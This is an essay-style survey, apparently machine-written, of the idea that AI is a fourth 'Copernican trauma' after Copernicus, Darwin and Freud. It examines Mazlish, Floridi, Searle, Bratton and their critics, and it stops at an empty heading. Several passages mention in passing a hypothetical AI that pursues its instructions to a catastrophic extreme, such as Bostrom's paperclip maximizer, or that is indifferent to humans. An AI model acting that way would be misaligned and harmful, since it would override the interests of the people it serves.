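# AI as a Copernican Trauma: Does Machine Intelligence Make Humans Irrelevant or Demote Human Intelligence?

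## Freud's three blows to human pride, and the claim that AI is a fourth

Artificial intelligence (AI) now does many things that people once thought only people could do, and some philosophers, historians and computer scientists have asked how this changes humanity's picture of itself. One answer places AI at the end of a series of scientific discoveries that each took away a flattering belief. Astronomers found that the Earth is not the center of the universe, biologists found that humans descend from other animals, and psychoanalysts held that people neither fully know nor fully govern their own minds. On this view, machines now show that intelligence is not unique to humans either. The philosopher of technology Benjamin Bratton calls the distress that such a discovery causes a Copernican trauma. How much people lose along with the belief remains an open question. They may only have to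 stop thinking of human intelligence as the sole or highest kind, or they may find that little in the world depends on them any longer, or that machines take their place.

Freud (1920) drew up his series of three blows to human pride to explain why people disliked psychoanalysis, the theory and treatment of nervous disorders that he had founded in Vienna. The paper, *One of the Difficulties of Psycho-Analysis*, first appeared in 1917, before the computer existed.

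### The three blows

The difficulty in Freud's title was emotional. He thought psychoanalysis put people off, and that people struggle to understand a subject they approach without sympathy. To explain the aversion, he drew on his theory of libido, the mental side of the sexual instinct. He supposed that an infant directs all its libido at itself, a state he called narcissism. Growing up means turning libido toward other people and things, but some always stays directed at the self, and the rest can return to it. Mankind as a whole also has a self-love, he wrote, and scientific research had badly wounded it three times. Later writers call such an injury a narcissistic wound.

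Copernicus dealt the cosmological blow. People had believed that the Earth stood still while the sun, moon and planets circled it, and Freud thought they had come by this belief innocently, since nobody feels the Earth move and everyone stands in the middle of their own horizon. Pride entered with a further belief, that the central position was a visible mark of humanity's dominance. Freud conceded that Copernicus was not the first to deny the Earth its place. The Pythagoreans had doubted it, and in the third century BC Aristarchus of Samos had said that the Earth was much smaller than the sun and moved around it. Human self-love suffered only when the discovery "achieved general recognition". By Freud's own account, then, a true theory can lie about for some eighteen centuries and hurt hardly anybody. Anyone who wants to add AI to his list has to show something about what people have come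 to believe, as well as something about machines. (Historians also dispute whether Copernicus's readers felt demoted at all.)

Freud's account of the biological blow distinguishes humans' power over other animals from their belief that they are different in nature. Humans first gained dominance over the other animals, then put a gulf between animal nature and their own by denying animals any power of reason and claiming an immortal soul and divine descent for themselves. He thought this conceit was learned and arose late, because children are not surprised when animals talk in fairy tales, and peoples with totems readily trace their families back to an animal ancestor. Charles Darwin, with "his collaborators and predecessors", closed the gulf. Freud wrote that man is neither different from the animals nor better than they are. Darwin's discovery destroyed a belief about human nature but left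 human power over animals intact, and people went on farming, hunting and caging them as before.

Freud thought the psychological blow was the most painful. People feel that they know everything important that happens in their own minds and that their will carries out what they decide. In a neurosis, however, thoughts arise that the sufferer can neither trace nor drive away. Freud's explanation was that a part of the sufferer's own mind has withdrawn from their knowledge and control. He compared the ego (the conscious self) to an absolute ruler who relies on the reports of his highest officials and never goes down to hear the people. He argued that nobody can wholly tame the sexual impulses, and that mental processes are in themselves unconscious and reach the ego only through incomplete and unreliable perception. Together, these claims meant that the ego "is not master in its own house".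 Here too Freud named a predecessor, the philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer. He thought the public had spared Schopenhauer the hostility it showed psychoanalysis because philosophers assert such things in the abstract, whereas psychoanalysts prove them on material that touches each person individually.

Freud ended the list with his own theory, which let him place himself beside Copernicus and Darwin and explain why people rejected psychoanalysis. He didn't have to answer his critics, because he could treat their disbelief as another sign of injured pride. People do sometimes reject a theory because it hurts, but they also reject theories because the evidence is poor, and hurt feelings don't show which has happened. Freud quoted nobody whom Copernicus or Darwin had wounded. He inferred the "self-love of mankind" from infants and patients and applied it to the whole species. This was a conjecture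 about why some findings meet resistance, and the writers who later extended the list adopted the same conjecture.

### How the computer joined the list

Bruce Mazlish, a historian at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), added the machine to Freud's list in a 1967 article called "The Fourth Discontinuity". According to Byrne, in *Technology and Human Existence*, Mazlish took the idea from Freud by way of the psychologist Jerome Bruner, who had recently reformulated it. Mazlish recast Freud's blows as the overcoming of discontinuities, the sharp breaks that people imagine between themselves and something else. Copernicus joined humans to the rest of the universe, Darwin joined them to the animals, and Freud joined the conscious mind to the unconscious one. Mazlish wrote that the remaining break, between humans and machines, was "no longer tenable, in spite of the shock to our egos".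 The technology writer Kevin Kelly, who retells the argument on his site The Technium, describes each step as a loss of exceptional status, in which people who thought they stood apart found that they were part of a continuum. The argument challenges human exceptionalism, the view that humans differ from animals and machines in kind and not only in degree.

Mazlish expected people to recover from the shock. Byrne reports that Mazlish thought it therapeutically important for them to adopt a positive attitude to machines, as their ancestors had come to terms with astronomy and evolution. Mazlish later turned the article into a book. According to Publishers Weekly's short notice of it, *The Fourth Discontinuity* (1993), he predicted that people will grow more mechanical in body and mind until they become something like a new species, *Homo comboticus*, which will replace "precomputer Man".

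Mazlish's evidence was largely historical: the golem of Jewish legend, an eighteenth-century mechanical duck that seemed to eat and digest, Charles Babbage's calculating engine, and the work of Pavlov and Freud on the mechanical side of behavior. The Kirkus reviewer of *The Fourth Discontinuity* accepted that people and machines have shaped each other over time, but found the claim that they share an essential nature "destined to remain a metaphor". This is a good objection, because two things can shape each other and still be different in kind, as bees and flowers have for millions of years. Mazlish needed to show that humans and machines do the same thing in the same way, or at least that the differences do not matter, which a history of automata cannot do.

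Grabiner (1986), in *Computers and the Nature of Man*, surveyed the AI researchers and philosophers who argued over that question. She too placed the computer after Copernicus and Darwin, though she left out Freud, and she argued that disputes about AI are really disputes about people. The worry is that if a machine can do what a person does, perhaps a person is just that sort of machine. Her most telling example is ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT described in 1966. ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist by simple matching. If a user mentioned their mother, it asked to hear more about the family, and when nothing in its script fitted, it returned to an earlier topic the user had introduced with the word "my". People were very impressed, and some suggested that such programs could offer therapy cheaply and on a large scale. Weizenbaum, who knew how little intelligence the program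 had, was appalled. He took the reaction to mean that a great many people already thought of human beings as complicated machines.

The episode fits Freud's pattern badly. The users gave up a distinction between people and machines without apparent pain, while the man who was distressed still believed in it. It therefore helps to distinguish decentering, the loss of a belief that humans stand at the center of something, from a narcissistic wound, the hurt that may come with that loss.

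Luciano Floridi, who was professor of philosophy and ethics of information at Oxford when he made the idea of a "fourth revolution" widely known, is mostly concerned with decentering. *The Fourth Revolution in our Self-Understanding* (Floridi, 2014) distinguishes two ways in which science changes people's understanding, an "extrovert" one about the world and an "introvert" one about themselves. Floridi adds that Copernicus probably intended only the first. In his account, the fourth revolution began in the 1950s with computer science, and its champion is the mathematician Alan Turing. In *Rebooting Philosophy*, Floridi writes that people are discovering that they are connected "informational agents" rather than self-standing individuals, and that they share an environment of information, the infosphere, with other organisms and with engineered devices. Their intelligent behavior now has a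 rival in the smart behavior of artefacts, and their choices look less free once a company can predict and steer them.

Floridi also called Freud's version of the list "blatantly self-serving", but he kept it and suggested replacing Freud with cognitive science or neuroscience, which also give reasons to think that minds are not transparent to themselves. This is a sensible repair, though without psychoanalysis the list still records changes in what people believed about themselves but no longer comes with a theory of why such changes should hurt.

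### Searle's objection to the fourth revolution

In October 2014 the philosopher John Searle attacked Floridi's book *The Fourth Revolution* in a review that also criticized Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book about the danger from machines smarter than people (*John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence*, The Hedgehog Review, 2014). Searle was already famous for arguing that a computer can manipulate symbols correctly without understanding them. Floridi wrote an angry letter in reply, which The New York Review of Books printed with Searle's answer.

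Searle distinguishes things that exist whatever anyone thinks about them, such as mountains, from things that exist only relative to an observer, such as money. A banknote is money only because people treat it as money. He puts the solar system, natural selection and the unconscious in the first group, and the information in a book or a computer in the second, because marks and voltages become information only when a conscious mind interprets them. He concludes that the information revolution differs from the three before it, which concerned facts that don't depend on an observer. Searle added that he could find nothing in Turing's work remotely like Floridi's views, and asked for quotations.

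In his letter, Floridi rejects the choice between observer-relative and observer-independent, and argues that many things are relational. Whether a substance counts as food depends on both the substance and the organism eating it, but sand is never food. Likewise, a train timetable carries information only for the right kind of receiver, though this does not make its content a matter of opinion. His essay *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L* lists "observer-relative or observer-independent" among the dichotomies that philosophers love too much. Searle's review also said that Floridi saw himself as the successor to Copernicus, Darwin and Freud. Floridi called this a mistake, since he explicitly attributes the fourth revolution to Turing.

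The food example is a weaker reply to Searle than it seems, because he can agree that a timetable needs a suitable receiver and still insist that only a conscious being is suitable. If he is right, conscious beings stand at the center of the world of information, since without them it would contain none. His objection damages Floridi's larger claims about a reality made of information much more than it damages the observation that started the argument. *Luciano Floridi responds to NYROB review of The Fourth Revolution* describes the machines that humble people as ordinary artefacts that beat them at more and more tasks while being "no cleverer than a toaster". They succeed largely because people have rebuilt their surroundings to suit them. A clerk can lose a job to such a device whether or not it handles "information" in Searle's strict sense.

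### From smart toasters to the apex of intelligence

Floridi made that comparison in 2014, before anyone could hold a long conversation with a computer, and the most recent writers to add to Freud's list claim much more for machines. Cambria, Mao and colleagues (2026), who include the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, describe AI as a fourth "decentering revolution". They call its effect cognitive decentering, which they define as the displacement of humans from "the perceived apex of intelligence". They do not think it matters here whether a machine is conscious. They see intelligence as a capacity to do certain things, which different materials can realize.

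Part of their argument is that current AI systems model intuition well, though intuition might have seemed a human ability that rule-following machines could not match. Earlier programmers wrote rules for manipulating symbols because they thought reasoning was the highest form of thought. Neural networks work by similarity instead. The argument's example is a choice between two absurd claims: either all cats are male and all dogs female, or all cats are female and all dogs male. Logic cannot decide between them, but most men in Western culture find the second more plausible because the pattern of brain activity that stands for "dog" resembles the one for "man" more than the one for "woman". An artificial network can hold similarities of the same sort.

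Their examples are AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins in hours where human teams needed months or years, AlphaGo, which defeated professional players of the board game Go, and programs that write and paint. At one point they disclaim broad "cognitive superiority" and claim only strong performance on particular tasks under specified conditions. Elsewhere they write as if humans had already lost their place as the most intelligent. The cautious claim falls short of what the definition requires, because outperforming humans at Go and at predicting protein shapes shows superiority in only two tasks, and it is a further question whether intelligence can be ranked on a single scale at all.

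They say the new revolution also differs from the old ones in how people experience it. Few people ever had to think about the Earth's orbit in daily life, whereas predictive text and automated translation bring cognitive decentering into the working day. They borrow from Freud an account of how people defend themselves. Some deny the change by treating AI as a mere tool and insisting that "real" understanding remains untouched. Others imagine the machine as a rival super-agent and project their own fears of dependency and lost control onto it.

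The weakness of Freud's 1917 paper recurs here. Searle argued that computers do not understand, and calling his conclusion a defense does not show where his argument fails. Floridi, whom Cambria and colleagues cite in support, says flatly that digital systems cannot think or know, so the description partly fits him too. The diagnosis of people who fear AI is open to the same objection, because a fear may serve as a psychological defense and still be correct. Cambria and colleagues themselves mention the possibility that superintelligent AI will make humans "irrelevant or extinct", and they admit that in the much longer term it is unclear whether collaboration between people and machines will work.

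### What "central" can mean

Part of the trouble is that all these writers speak of a center, and they do not all mean the same thing by it. In their opening pages and later, Cambria and colleagues say that AI challenges the assumptions that human intelligence is "uniquely superior", that it is different in quality from the artificial kind, that it is the "default measure" of reasoning and creativity, and that it is central to decision-making. These are separate beliefs about human intelligence:

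- Uniqueness: only humans have intelligence of the relevant kind.
- Supremacy: nothing is more intelligent than humans.
- Standard: human intelligence is the measure by which any other is judged.
- Indispensability: the world's important work and decisions need human intelligence.

If a second doctor moves to a village that had only one, the first is no longer unique, though she may still be the better of the two. If the newcomer is better, the first doctor loses her supremacy, but the villagers may still judge him by how closely he follows her methods. If they start counting how many of each doctor's patients recover instead, she stops being the standard too. She is still indispensable if there are more sick people than one doctor can treat.

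The losses don't have to come in that order. A newcomer who was slightly worse but very cheap, and who could see everybody on the same day, might put the old doctor out of work even if she was still the best doctor in the district. Floridi's toasters threaten people in this way. They understand nothing, so they leave human understanding unique, but they can still take over tasks. Mazlish's argument allows the reverse. If humans and machines differ only in degree, humans are not strictly unique, but they might be as necessary as ever.

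Demotion here means the loss of uniqueness, supremacy or status as the standard. It doesn't settle whether anything important still needs people, or what people are morally worth. Cambria and colleagues likewise write that dignity need not rest on cognitive supremacy. Freud's biological blow is a rough precedent, since it took away a belief in a special human nature but left humans in charge of other animals.

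### Four conclusions that people draw

Writers who agree that AI decenters humanity make very different predictions. Some expect humans to survive but become irrelevant, with little depending on what they do or think. Byrne's symbol for this was the "fireman" on a diesel locomotive, who still rode in the engine although it had no boiler for him to stoke. Byrne noted that people often suggested the whole human race would become obsolete but seldom believed it. His own worry was about distribution, because an inventor may improve life for the species while making everyone else matter less. For most people, he wrote, the ones who make the decisions and reap the benefits are "they" and not "we". Many people could therefore become irrelevant while a few owners or officials remained as important as ever.

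Replacement goes further, with machines taking over human roles or succeeding humans as the leading form of intelligent life. *Homo comboticus* is a mild version, in which the successors are altered people. Samuel Butler imagined a harsher one in his nineteenth-century novel *Erewhon*, whose characters fear that their own machines will gradually supersede them, until humans rank beside machines as the beasts of the field now rank beside humans. They would rather accept a drastic fall in population than let that happen. Extinction is the death of all humans, and it does not follow from any of the four lost beliefs. Many animals have survived alongside people who outclass them, and a plague could wipe out even a species that nothing outclasses. Anyone who predicts extinction by AI has to explain what would kill everyone and why nobody would prevent it.

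The fourth conclusion draws on the theory of distributed intelligence, in which intelligence belongs to people, language, institutions and tools working together. This calls into question the other three conclusions' assumption that intelligence sits inside individual heads and that a machine can therefore be compared with a person to see which has more. Cambria and colleagues recommend that the culture come to treat intelligence as "distributed" in this way. The idea is probably older than they had in mind, since Byrne quotes the anthropologist Weston La Barre, who wrote in 1954 that the real unit of human evolution was no longer the body but all of mankind's brains together with everything their hands could manipulate. If La Barre was right, a computer belongs as much on the human side of the comparison as on the machine side.

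## Benjamin Bratton's argument and the dispute over it

Benjamin Bratton is a professor at the University of California, San Diego, and directs Antikythera, a research program at the Berggruen Institute. In 2024 the institute's magazine, Noema, published his essay *The Five Stages Of AI Grief*, in which he called AI "a Copernican Trauma in the making" and described most Western talk about AI as mourning for a lost belief. Unlike many people who think AI dethrones humanity, he thought this was good news.

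### The steps of the argument

Bratton wrote a polemic, with jokes, and did not lay out his reasoning in order. It has four premises:

1. Humans have learned to make intelligence artificially, as their ancestors learned to make heat, shelter and images.
2. Intelligence is therefore not unique to humans, and it is not what it seems to be or what it feels like from the inside.
3. This discovery breaks up a belief at the foundation of people's culture, which is a trauma.
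4. Trauma brings grief, and the grief shows in how people talk about AI.

Bratton accepts that the trauma demotes human intelligence, but he denies that it means humans are irrelevant, replaceable or at war with their own creations. He also denies that advanced machine intelligence suggests their extinction. For him, the trauma means that "human intelligence is not what human intelligence thought it was all this time", because it exists even more in language and other lasting structures of communication than in individual brains.

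Bratton hardly argues for the first premise directly, and he says that the definitions of intelligence and mind are open to debate. He makes his case mostly in replies to people who deny that AI is intelligent. To those who say that a machine cannot write a great opera, he answers that they cannot write one either, yet would still call themselves intelligent. This is a good reply, since few humans could meet the standard. Another critic calls AI "neither artificial nor intelligent". Bratton answers that the critic's own description supports both words. The critic describes something that people make out of minerals, which is what "artificial" means, and that pursues goals by prediction and modeling, which Bratton considers a large part of any definition of intelligence. The strength of this last point depends on how large a part it is, since a thermostat that checks the weather forecast also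 pursues a goal by prediction.

Antikythera states the principle behind such replies on its research site, which is that new evidence must update the category of intelligence and should not be judged by the inherited one. Categories do change in this way, as when naturalists stopped classing whales as fish. But they moved the whales because they already had some idea of what a mammal was. Without some prior idea of intelligence, nobody could tell whether a chatbot is evidence about intelligence or about something else.

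The second premise combines the claim that human intelligence is not unique with the claim that human thought is not what it feels like, and the two need different support. An aircraft proves that birds are not the only things that fly, but it reveals little about how birds do it because it does not flap its wings. Similarly, a machine that reasoned in a wholly unhuman way would show that human intelligence is not unique, but it would not change people's picture of their own minds. For the second claim, Bratton needs evidence that machines and brains work alike. He offered some in "After Alignment", a 2023 lecture that Antikythera published. He said that research on how AI systems find edges in images had pointed scientists to an unidentified mechanism in the human brain that does more or less the same thing. He also said that the repeated predictions of language models correspond to those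 of biological neurons. He concluded that people were "stochastic parrots" after all, borrowing a phrase that critics had coined for programs that string likely words together without understanding them. Findings of this kind would support the second claim, but he left them out of the 2024 essay.

Bratton simply asserts the third premise. He writes that the death of a belief is as painful as the death of a loved one, and he infers the pain from how heated the debate is. The blogger Stephen Downes, in a note on Downes.ca (2024), fully agreed that AI shows intelligence is not unique to humans, but thought the proper word for this was "revolution". People can evidently accept the discovery without mourning. Bratton himself ends his essay by saying that he does not feel grief.

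### The 2015 essay and Carrico's reply

Bratton (2015) had written about Copernican traumas nine years earlier, in *Outing Artificial Intelligence*, without presenting them as something to grieve. He was objecting to the use of the Turing test, in which a machine passes if a person conversing with it takes it for a human, and he pointed out that nobody tests an aircraft by trying to fool birds. Turing had compared religious objections to thinking machines with the old objections to Copernican astronomy, and Bratton took up the comparison. He called Copernican traumas "priceless accomplishments" because they free people from false beliefs about their own centrality.

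Bratton's chapter in Pasquinelli's anthology *Alleys of Your Mind* contains a better argument against human uniqueness than anything in the 2024 essay. He says that either there is no general intelligence and the human kind is one limited kind among many, or general intelligence exists and, because it is general, it does not matter what sort of entity has it. In both cases human intelligence is special but not unique. The argument shows that other things *could* be intelligent, but it cannot show that any machine is. And if there are only limited kinds of intelligence, humans might still be the only ones with theirs.

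Bratton also thought that looking for human likeness did harm. In his view, philosophers had failed to recognize that whales and dolphins have minds, and so missed the agony people caused them. Anyone who expects a dangerous machine to hate humans will overlook one that follows its makers' instructions exactly, to a catastrophic extreme. His example was Nick Bostrom's imaginary AI that turns all available matter, including the Earth, into paperclips. Pasquinelli reports in his introduction to the book that Bratton suggested people may fear being ignored by AI even more than being annihilated by it.

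Dale Carrico, who taught rhetoric at the University of California, Berkeley, replied in *Artificial Intelligence as Alien Intelligence* within days of a version of the essay appearing in The New York Times. He agreed that film villains are a poor guide to computers, but asked why Bratton dismissed machine malice as folklore yet kept the ideas of machine indifference and machine intelligence. If a bulldozer with an incapacitated driver swerved into a crowded street, he argued, crediting the bulldozer with a mind would not help anyone understand the danger.

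Carrico's main concern was responsibility. Bankers chose to use the trading programs of the 2008 financial crisis and profited from them. People also decide to use a credit score in place of a judgment about who may buy a house, and people deploy every "autonomous" weapon. Carrico argued that describing the software as an alien intelligence lets these people escape responsibility. He compared the software to legislation, which lobbyists sometimes write word for word. Those lobbyists would benefit if the public came to think of the law as a creature with a will of its own.

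This is a strong objection to how people talk about machines, but it does not show that machines lack intelligence. A dog's owner has to pay for the damage it does even though the dog has a mind of its own. Carrico also relied on the "serial failure" of AI research and treated the "smart" car as marketing hyperbole, and that part of his case has dated badly. By 2024, driverless cars were on the road in San Francisco, and Bratton wrote about a crowd there that had set fire to one.

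Carrico ended by using Freud to argue against Bratton. He suggested that people lost their place at the center of the universe but gained great powers of prediction and control, so they may only have exchanged one megalomania for another. Freud's own claim, that people do not govern their own minds, was much more humbling. Carrico wondered, without giving evidence, whether people who can no longer believe they have a sovereign will might console themselves by attributing one to their machines.

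### Five kinds of grief

Bratton took his five headings from the psychiatrist Elisabeth Kübler-Ross, whose book *On Death and Dying* (1969) described denial, anger, bargaining, depression and acceptance. Psychologists dispute whether grief comes in stages, but Bratton's argument does not depend on this, because he says his stages follow no order and the same person can be in more than one.

Bratton uses "denial" for the claim that AI is not real, not intelligent or not important. Some who make this claim follow the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who held that intelligence depends on having a body. Others, in Bratton's account, call AI unreal for the political reason that capitalist corporations make it, and add in the same sentence that it must be stopped. A third group staked their reputations against deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. Bratton's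 example is Gary Marcus, a well-known skeptic. Bratton borrows the idea of a "Marcus Loop" from Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google. In this loop, a critic says that something is impossible, then that it doesn't really count, then that it will soon fail, and finally that it is bad for society. Bratton concedes that denial has been useful, since precise refutations of older AI programs helped bring about the shift to deep learning.

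Bratton argues that anger at AI unites people who agree on little else. He says reactionaries defend the soul, the left defends a vital and political human spark, and centrists defend humanity's role in history. He thinks all of them are protecting some version of human exceptionalism. He traces their arguments to the hostility toward big technology companies in the 2010s, when activists in Berlin campaigned against Google.

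Those who bargain hope to steer AI through law, ethics and "alignment", the effort to make AI act on human values. Bratton places legislators and Stanford's institute for "human-centered" AI in this group. He argues that states could control nuclear weapons by treaty because everybody understood what the weapons destroyed. Nobody yet knows what AI will do, or quite what it is, so well-meant rules will have unintended effects. He also doubts that researchers can discover a set of human values that is both universal and usable. These are serious arguments, but ignorance about a technology is at least as good a reason for caution as for leaving it unregulated.

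Bratton places the "doomers", who expect AI to cause a catastrophe, under depression, along with the scholars and journalists who see AI as a threat to their own duty to supervise society. He says Bostrom's institute at Oxford began by considering improbable disasters, which popular discussion then came to treat as inevitable. He suspects the idea of catastrophe attracts people in the industry because the power to bring humanity to the edge of extinction would make them very important.

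Acceptance is the belief that machine intelligence was inevitable. On this view, once there were digital computers, cheap hardware and enough text, somebody was going to build it. Bratton takes this more seriously than the other stages, but he distrusts the comfort of thinking that nobody has to feel guilty because nothing could have gone differently.

### Motives and arguments

Much of this has the same weakness as Freud's 1917 paper, because it explains why people hold their views without showing that the views are wrong. The doomers may well enjoy feeling important, but a machine may still cause a disaster by following a badly chosen instruction, as Bratton himself explained in 2015. Marcus may hate to admit mistakes, but that doesn't show which of his predictions failed. Bratton says that millions of people use AI every day in ways that Marcus once thought impossible, which would be good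 evidence against Marcus's judgment if the essay quoted the predictions.

Bratton anticipated the complaint. He writes that his stages are "mere typology", not a psychological diagnosis, and that each contains some truth and wisdom. In a talk the following year, he said the piece had "started as a bit of a joke". The disclaimer would be enough if he kept to it, but a typology only sorts positions, and Bratton also says what causes them. He writes that all the stages respond to the breakup of foundational beliefs and that each contains "neurosis and self-deception". Without these claims about people's minds, he would have a list of five common opinions about AI, plus his own, which he exempts from grief.

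The complaint is strongest for anger and depression, where Bratton offers little beyond claims about people's motives. He does answer several of the deniers, and his doubts about regulation would be worth considering whatever the regulators' motives.

Bratton did this again in 2025, when he blamed a "Critique Industry" of academics and artists for Europe's weakness in AI. He wrote that they had used up the attention and money available and driven talented Europeans to leave. In Cybernetic Forests' *Is the Media Studies Cabal in the Room With Us Right Now?*, a media scholar replied that the passage cited nobody and that Bratton had reduced the views of his fellow panelists at a Venice event to slogans. The scholar also argued that engineers leave because American employers pay much more and taxes are lower. That point responds to Bratton's argument, but the scholar then attributed his position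 to his funding from the Berggruen Institute and his supposed wish to stay close to power, neither of which affects whether the argument is sound.

### Weizenbaum's eager patient

Freud's story about wounded pride can also be used to criticize people who welcome being demoted. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA, used it this way half a century before Bratton's essay. In *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, Weizenbaum (1972) listed the familiar blows to human pride, with Galileo in place of Copernicus, and compared science to psychoanalysis because both may teach people things that damage their self-esteem. Patients usually resist such lessons, and a patient who takes a shattering insight too calmly may be refusing to let it sink in. Weizenbaum worried most about the patient who seizes on a humiliating interpretation that the analyst has offered only tentatively and immediately makes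 it the new foundation of his life, which Weizenbaum thought was the symptom of a major crisis.

Weizenbaum believed that civilization was entering such a crisis. One of his colleagues liked to call the brain "merely a meat machine", and Herbert Simon, one of the most senior American computer scientists, had written that a person, viewed as a behaving system, is quite simple. Weizenbaum thought AI had given them very little reason to believe this. He granted that programs were beginning to handle language in narrow settings, and that one called Dendral contained more knowledge of chemistry than many chemists with doctorates had. But he denied that a program was a theory of the mind just because it worked.

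Weizenbaum would surely have recognized his eager patient in Bratton, who calls it "the happiest news possible" that the evolution of intelligence does not peak with humans. Bratton could as easily have said that Weizenbaum was in denial. The same theory of wounded pride supports both diagnoses, so choosing between them depends on the strength of the evidence. Weizenbaum's patient was ill because he built his life on a mere suggestion, and accepting a conclusion that the evidence supports is not an illness. If the evidence from AI now goes well beyond suggestion, Weizenbaum's diagnosis loses most of its force.

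His other disagreement with his colleagues does not depend on how good the programs are. He wrote that people who call large computer systems inevitable surrender their humanity, and he thought it thoroughly immoral to build something because somebody else otherwise would. Bratton asks whether AI was bound to appear sooner or later. It may have been, but that would not excuse anyone for what they chose to build.

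### Lovelock and the meaning of "us"

Bratton calls his own position "non-grief". He is certain that AI will not keep its present form, and he warns against treating that form as fixed. He draws on the astrobiologist Sara Walker, who understands life as lineages that evolve over billions of years and counts technology as part of the same evolution. He also cites James Lovelock, who first proposed the Gaia hypothesis that the Earth and its living things form one self-regulating system. In his last book, *Novacene*, Lovelock wrote that life as people know it may be giving way to nonbiological forms of life and intelligence. Lovelock was dying and, by Bratton's account, perfectly content with the idea.

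Bratton then says that humans are neither irrelevant nor replaceable, but he offers this as a guess about why Lovelock was at peace and gives no argument for it. Lovelock is also an odd choice to support the claim. If the era in which humans carried complex intelligence is ending and something else is taking over, most people would call that replacement. Bratton might answer that nothing is lost, because he describes the whole process of evolution as "us". But then "us" no longer means human beings, and people who worry about their grandchildren will take little comfort if the process continues without them.

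Bratton's denial of human extinction is easier to defend if he means only that the discovery of machine intelligence does not imply it. He allows that AI carries real risks. If he is also predicting that humans will survive, he needs to address the danger he described in 2015, of a powerfully intelligent machine with no interest in humans, and he does not do so in the essay.

### What Bratton has added since 2024

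Bratton (2025) closed *A Philosophy of Planetary Computation*, a talk given in San Francisco in January 2025, by reading the passage on Lovelock almost word for word. He also named a new candidate for the most important Copernican trauma. If complex intelligence is to last for thousands of years, he said, people will have to create the conditions for it artificially, and they will not be able to control what follows. The 2024 essay had been about losing uniqueness rather than control. He also imagined 8 billion human minds living beside 80 billion machine minds at roughly the human level. By 2026, a lecture notice on Antikythera's *Agentworld x The Superdark Factory* page put the number of machine minds at a trillion, or 125 for every person.

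*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, published in March 2026 by Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, offers some support for the claim that humans are not irrelevant. The three, who all belong to a research team at Google, reject the picture of a single godlike machine that leaves everybody behind. They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new kinds of social organization, such as language, writing and bureaucracy, and they expect the next one to come from people and AI agents working together. "Crucially, humans remain in the loop", they write. They also report that AI models trained only to answer hard questions correctly begin, without further instruction, to debate with themselves from several points of view. In September 2026 Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and James Manyika published another piece that, according to the summary on Antikythera's website, also predicts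 that the next explosion will be social.

Bratton's view of bargaining is also softer in the March paper. In 2024 he called the idea of discoverable, universal human values a fragile foundation for alignment. Evans and colleagues want governments to have AI systems with explicit values, including transparency, equity and due process, and to use them to audit the systems of companies and other branches of government. For instance, a labor department's AI might check a corporation's hiring program for discrimination. In 2024, Bratton would probably have classed this proposal as bargaining, the third stage of grief.

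Even if intelligence is always social, the society need not include people. Evans and colleagues expect most of the minds in the next intelligence explosion to be non-biological. They also say that an agent's identity matters less than its ability to fill a role, just as a court works because "judge", "attorney" and "jury" are well-defined roles, whoever fills them. On that account, machines could fill them all. In one of their examples, humans are not up to the job: a financial regulator sends business school graduates with spreadsheets against trading platforms that use AI.

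Their best reason for keeping people involved is political. They argue that no concentration of intelligence, human or artificial, should regulate itself, so power must check power. This is a good reason for people to keep some of the work of government, but it does not show that they will succeed.

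## Whether the comparison with Copernicus holds

Bratton's phrase "Copernican trauma" presupposes that Copernicus's astronomy hurt people. Scholars have disputed this since the 1930s, and several think his first readers had more reason to feel flattered than hurt. Danielson (2001), in *The Great Copernican Cliché*, attributes the usual story to confusing geocentrism, the theory that the Earth is at the center of the universe, with anthropocentrism, the belief that humans are the universe's most important inhabitants or its purpose.

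### The lowest place in the universe

In Aristotle's physics, which medieval scholars inherited, the universe was a finite sphere with the stars on its outer shell. Heavy matter fell toward the center and fire rose away from it, so the Earth, being heavy, was at the center. Singham (2007), in *The Copernican myths*, writes that Arabic, Jewish and Christian scholars thought of the center as "a kind of squalid basement where all the muck collected". Dante put hell at the Earth's core. Heaven was up, and things were thought to be better the further they were from the center, so Copernicus brought the Earth's inhabitants closer to heaven when he moved the Earth out among the planets.

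This seems odd to modern readers, who expect important people to be in the middle of things. *A Persistent Myth* (Stoffel, 2022) explains it geometrically. People had always thought of the sky as up and the ground as down, and they kept this idea when they began to picture the heavens as a sphere around a round Earth. The center of a sphere is the point furthest from every part of its surface, so the center had to be the bottom. The ground of a flat world might have something underneath it, but nothing could be lower than the center of a sphere, because anyone who dug past it would be going up again.

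Danielson counts Galileo and Kepler among the Copernicans who were enthusiastic about humanity's rise "to the dance of the stars". In a later passage, *Dennis R. Danielson on Heliocentrism as a Promotion*, he adds that the new theory caused some scandal because it raised the lowly Earth and moved the Sun, which people associated with God, to the low position at the center. Copernicus and his followers therefore had to improve the center's reputation. The French philosopher Rémi Brague agrees that people felt promoted. The Claremont Review of Books quotes him as writing that the Copernican hypothesis was "far from being considered a wound", which contradicts Freud almost word for word.

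Early astronomers could reject Copernicus on the evidence, without the hurt pride that Freud assumed was behind resistance to such theories. Singham points out that they could not explain why objects fall if the Earth moves, and that Copernicus's system used more than thirty circles and predicted the planets' positions no more accurately than the old one. If the Earth circles the Sun, the stars should also seem to shift a little over the year. Nobody could detect a shift, so the stars had to be enormously far away. Because of an optical illusion, they also looked like small disks, and anything that showed a disk at such a distance would have to be gigantic. According to Nautilus' *The Popular Creation Story of Astronomy Is Wrong*, Kepler accepted a universe of giant stars around a comparatively tiny Sun, and his opponents attacked the idea as absurd. Danielson and Graney (2014) conclude that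 the observations favored a compromise by the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe, in which the other planets circle the Sun and the Sun circles a stationary Earth.

Several letters to Physics Today responded to Singham's article. Azaroff (2008), in *Dispelling myths and highlighting history of the heliocentric model*, defended the version that most people learn at school. He complained that Singham had left out facts that support it, such as Galileo's fear of the Church, and he thought the opposition came mainly from people who resisted any change to Aristotle's teaching. That may be true, but such people were not defending their own importance in particular, and Azaroff did not answer the point about the lowly center. Robert Oerter checked the one textbook that Singham had cited, found almost nothing of the popular story in it, and suspected a straw man. His complaint about the textbook seems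 fair, but people do tell the story. Singham quotes versions by Freud and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and UC Riverside's *Consciousness likely not unique earthlings paper says* (2026) still credits Copernicus and his successors with "a humbling series of discoveries".

### What the popular story gets right

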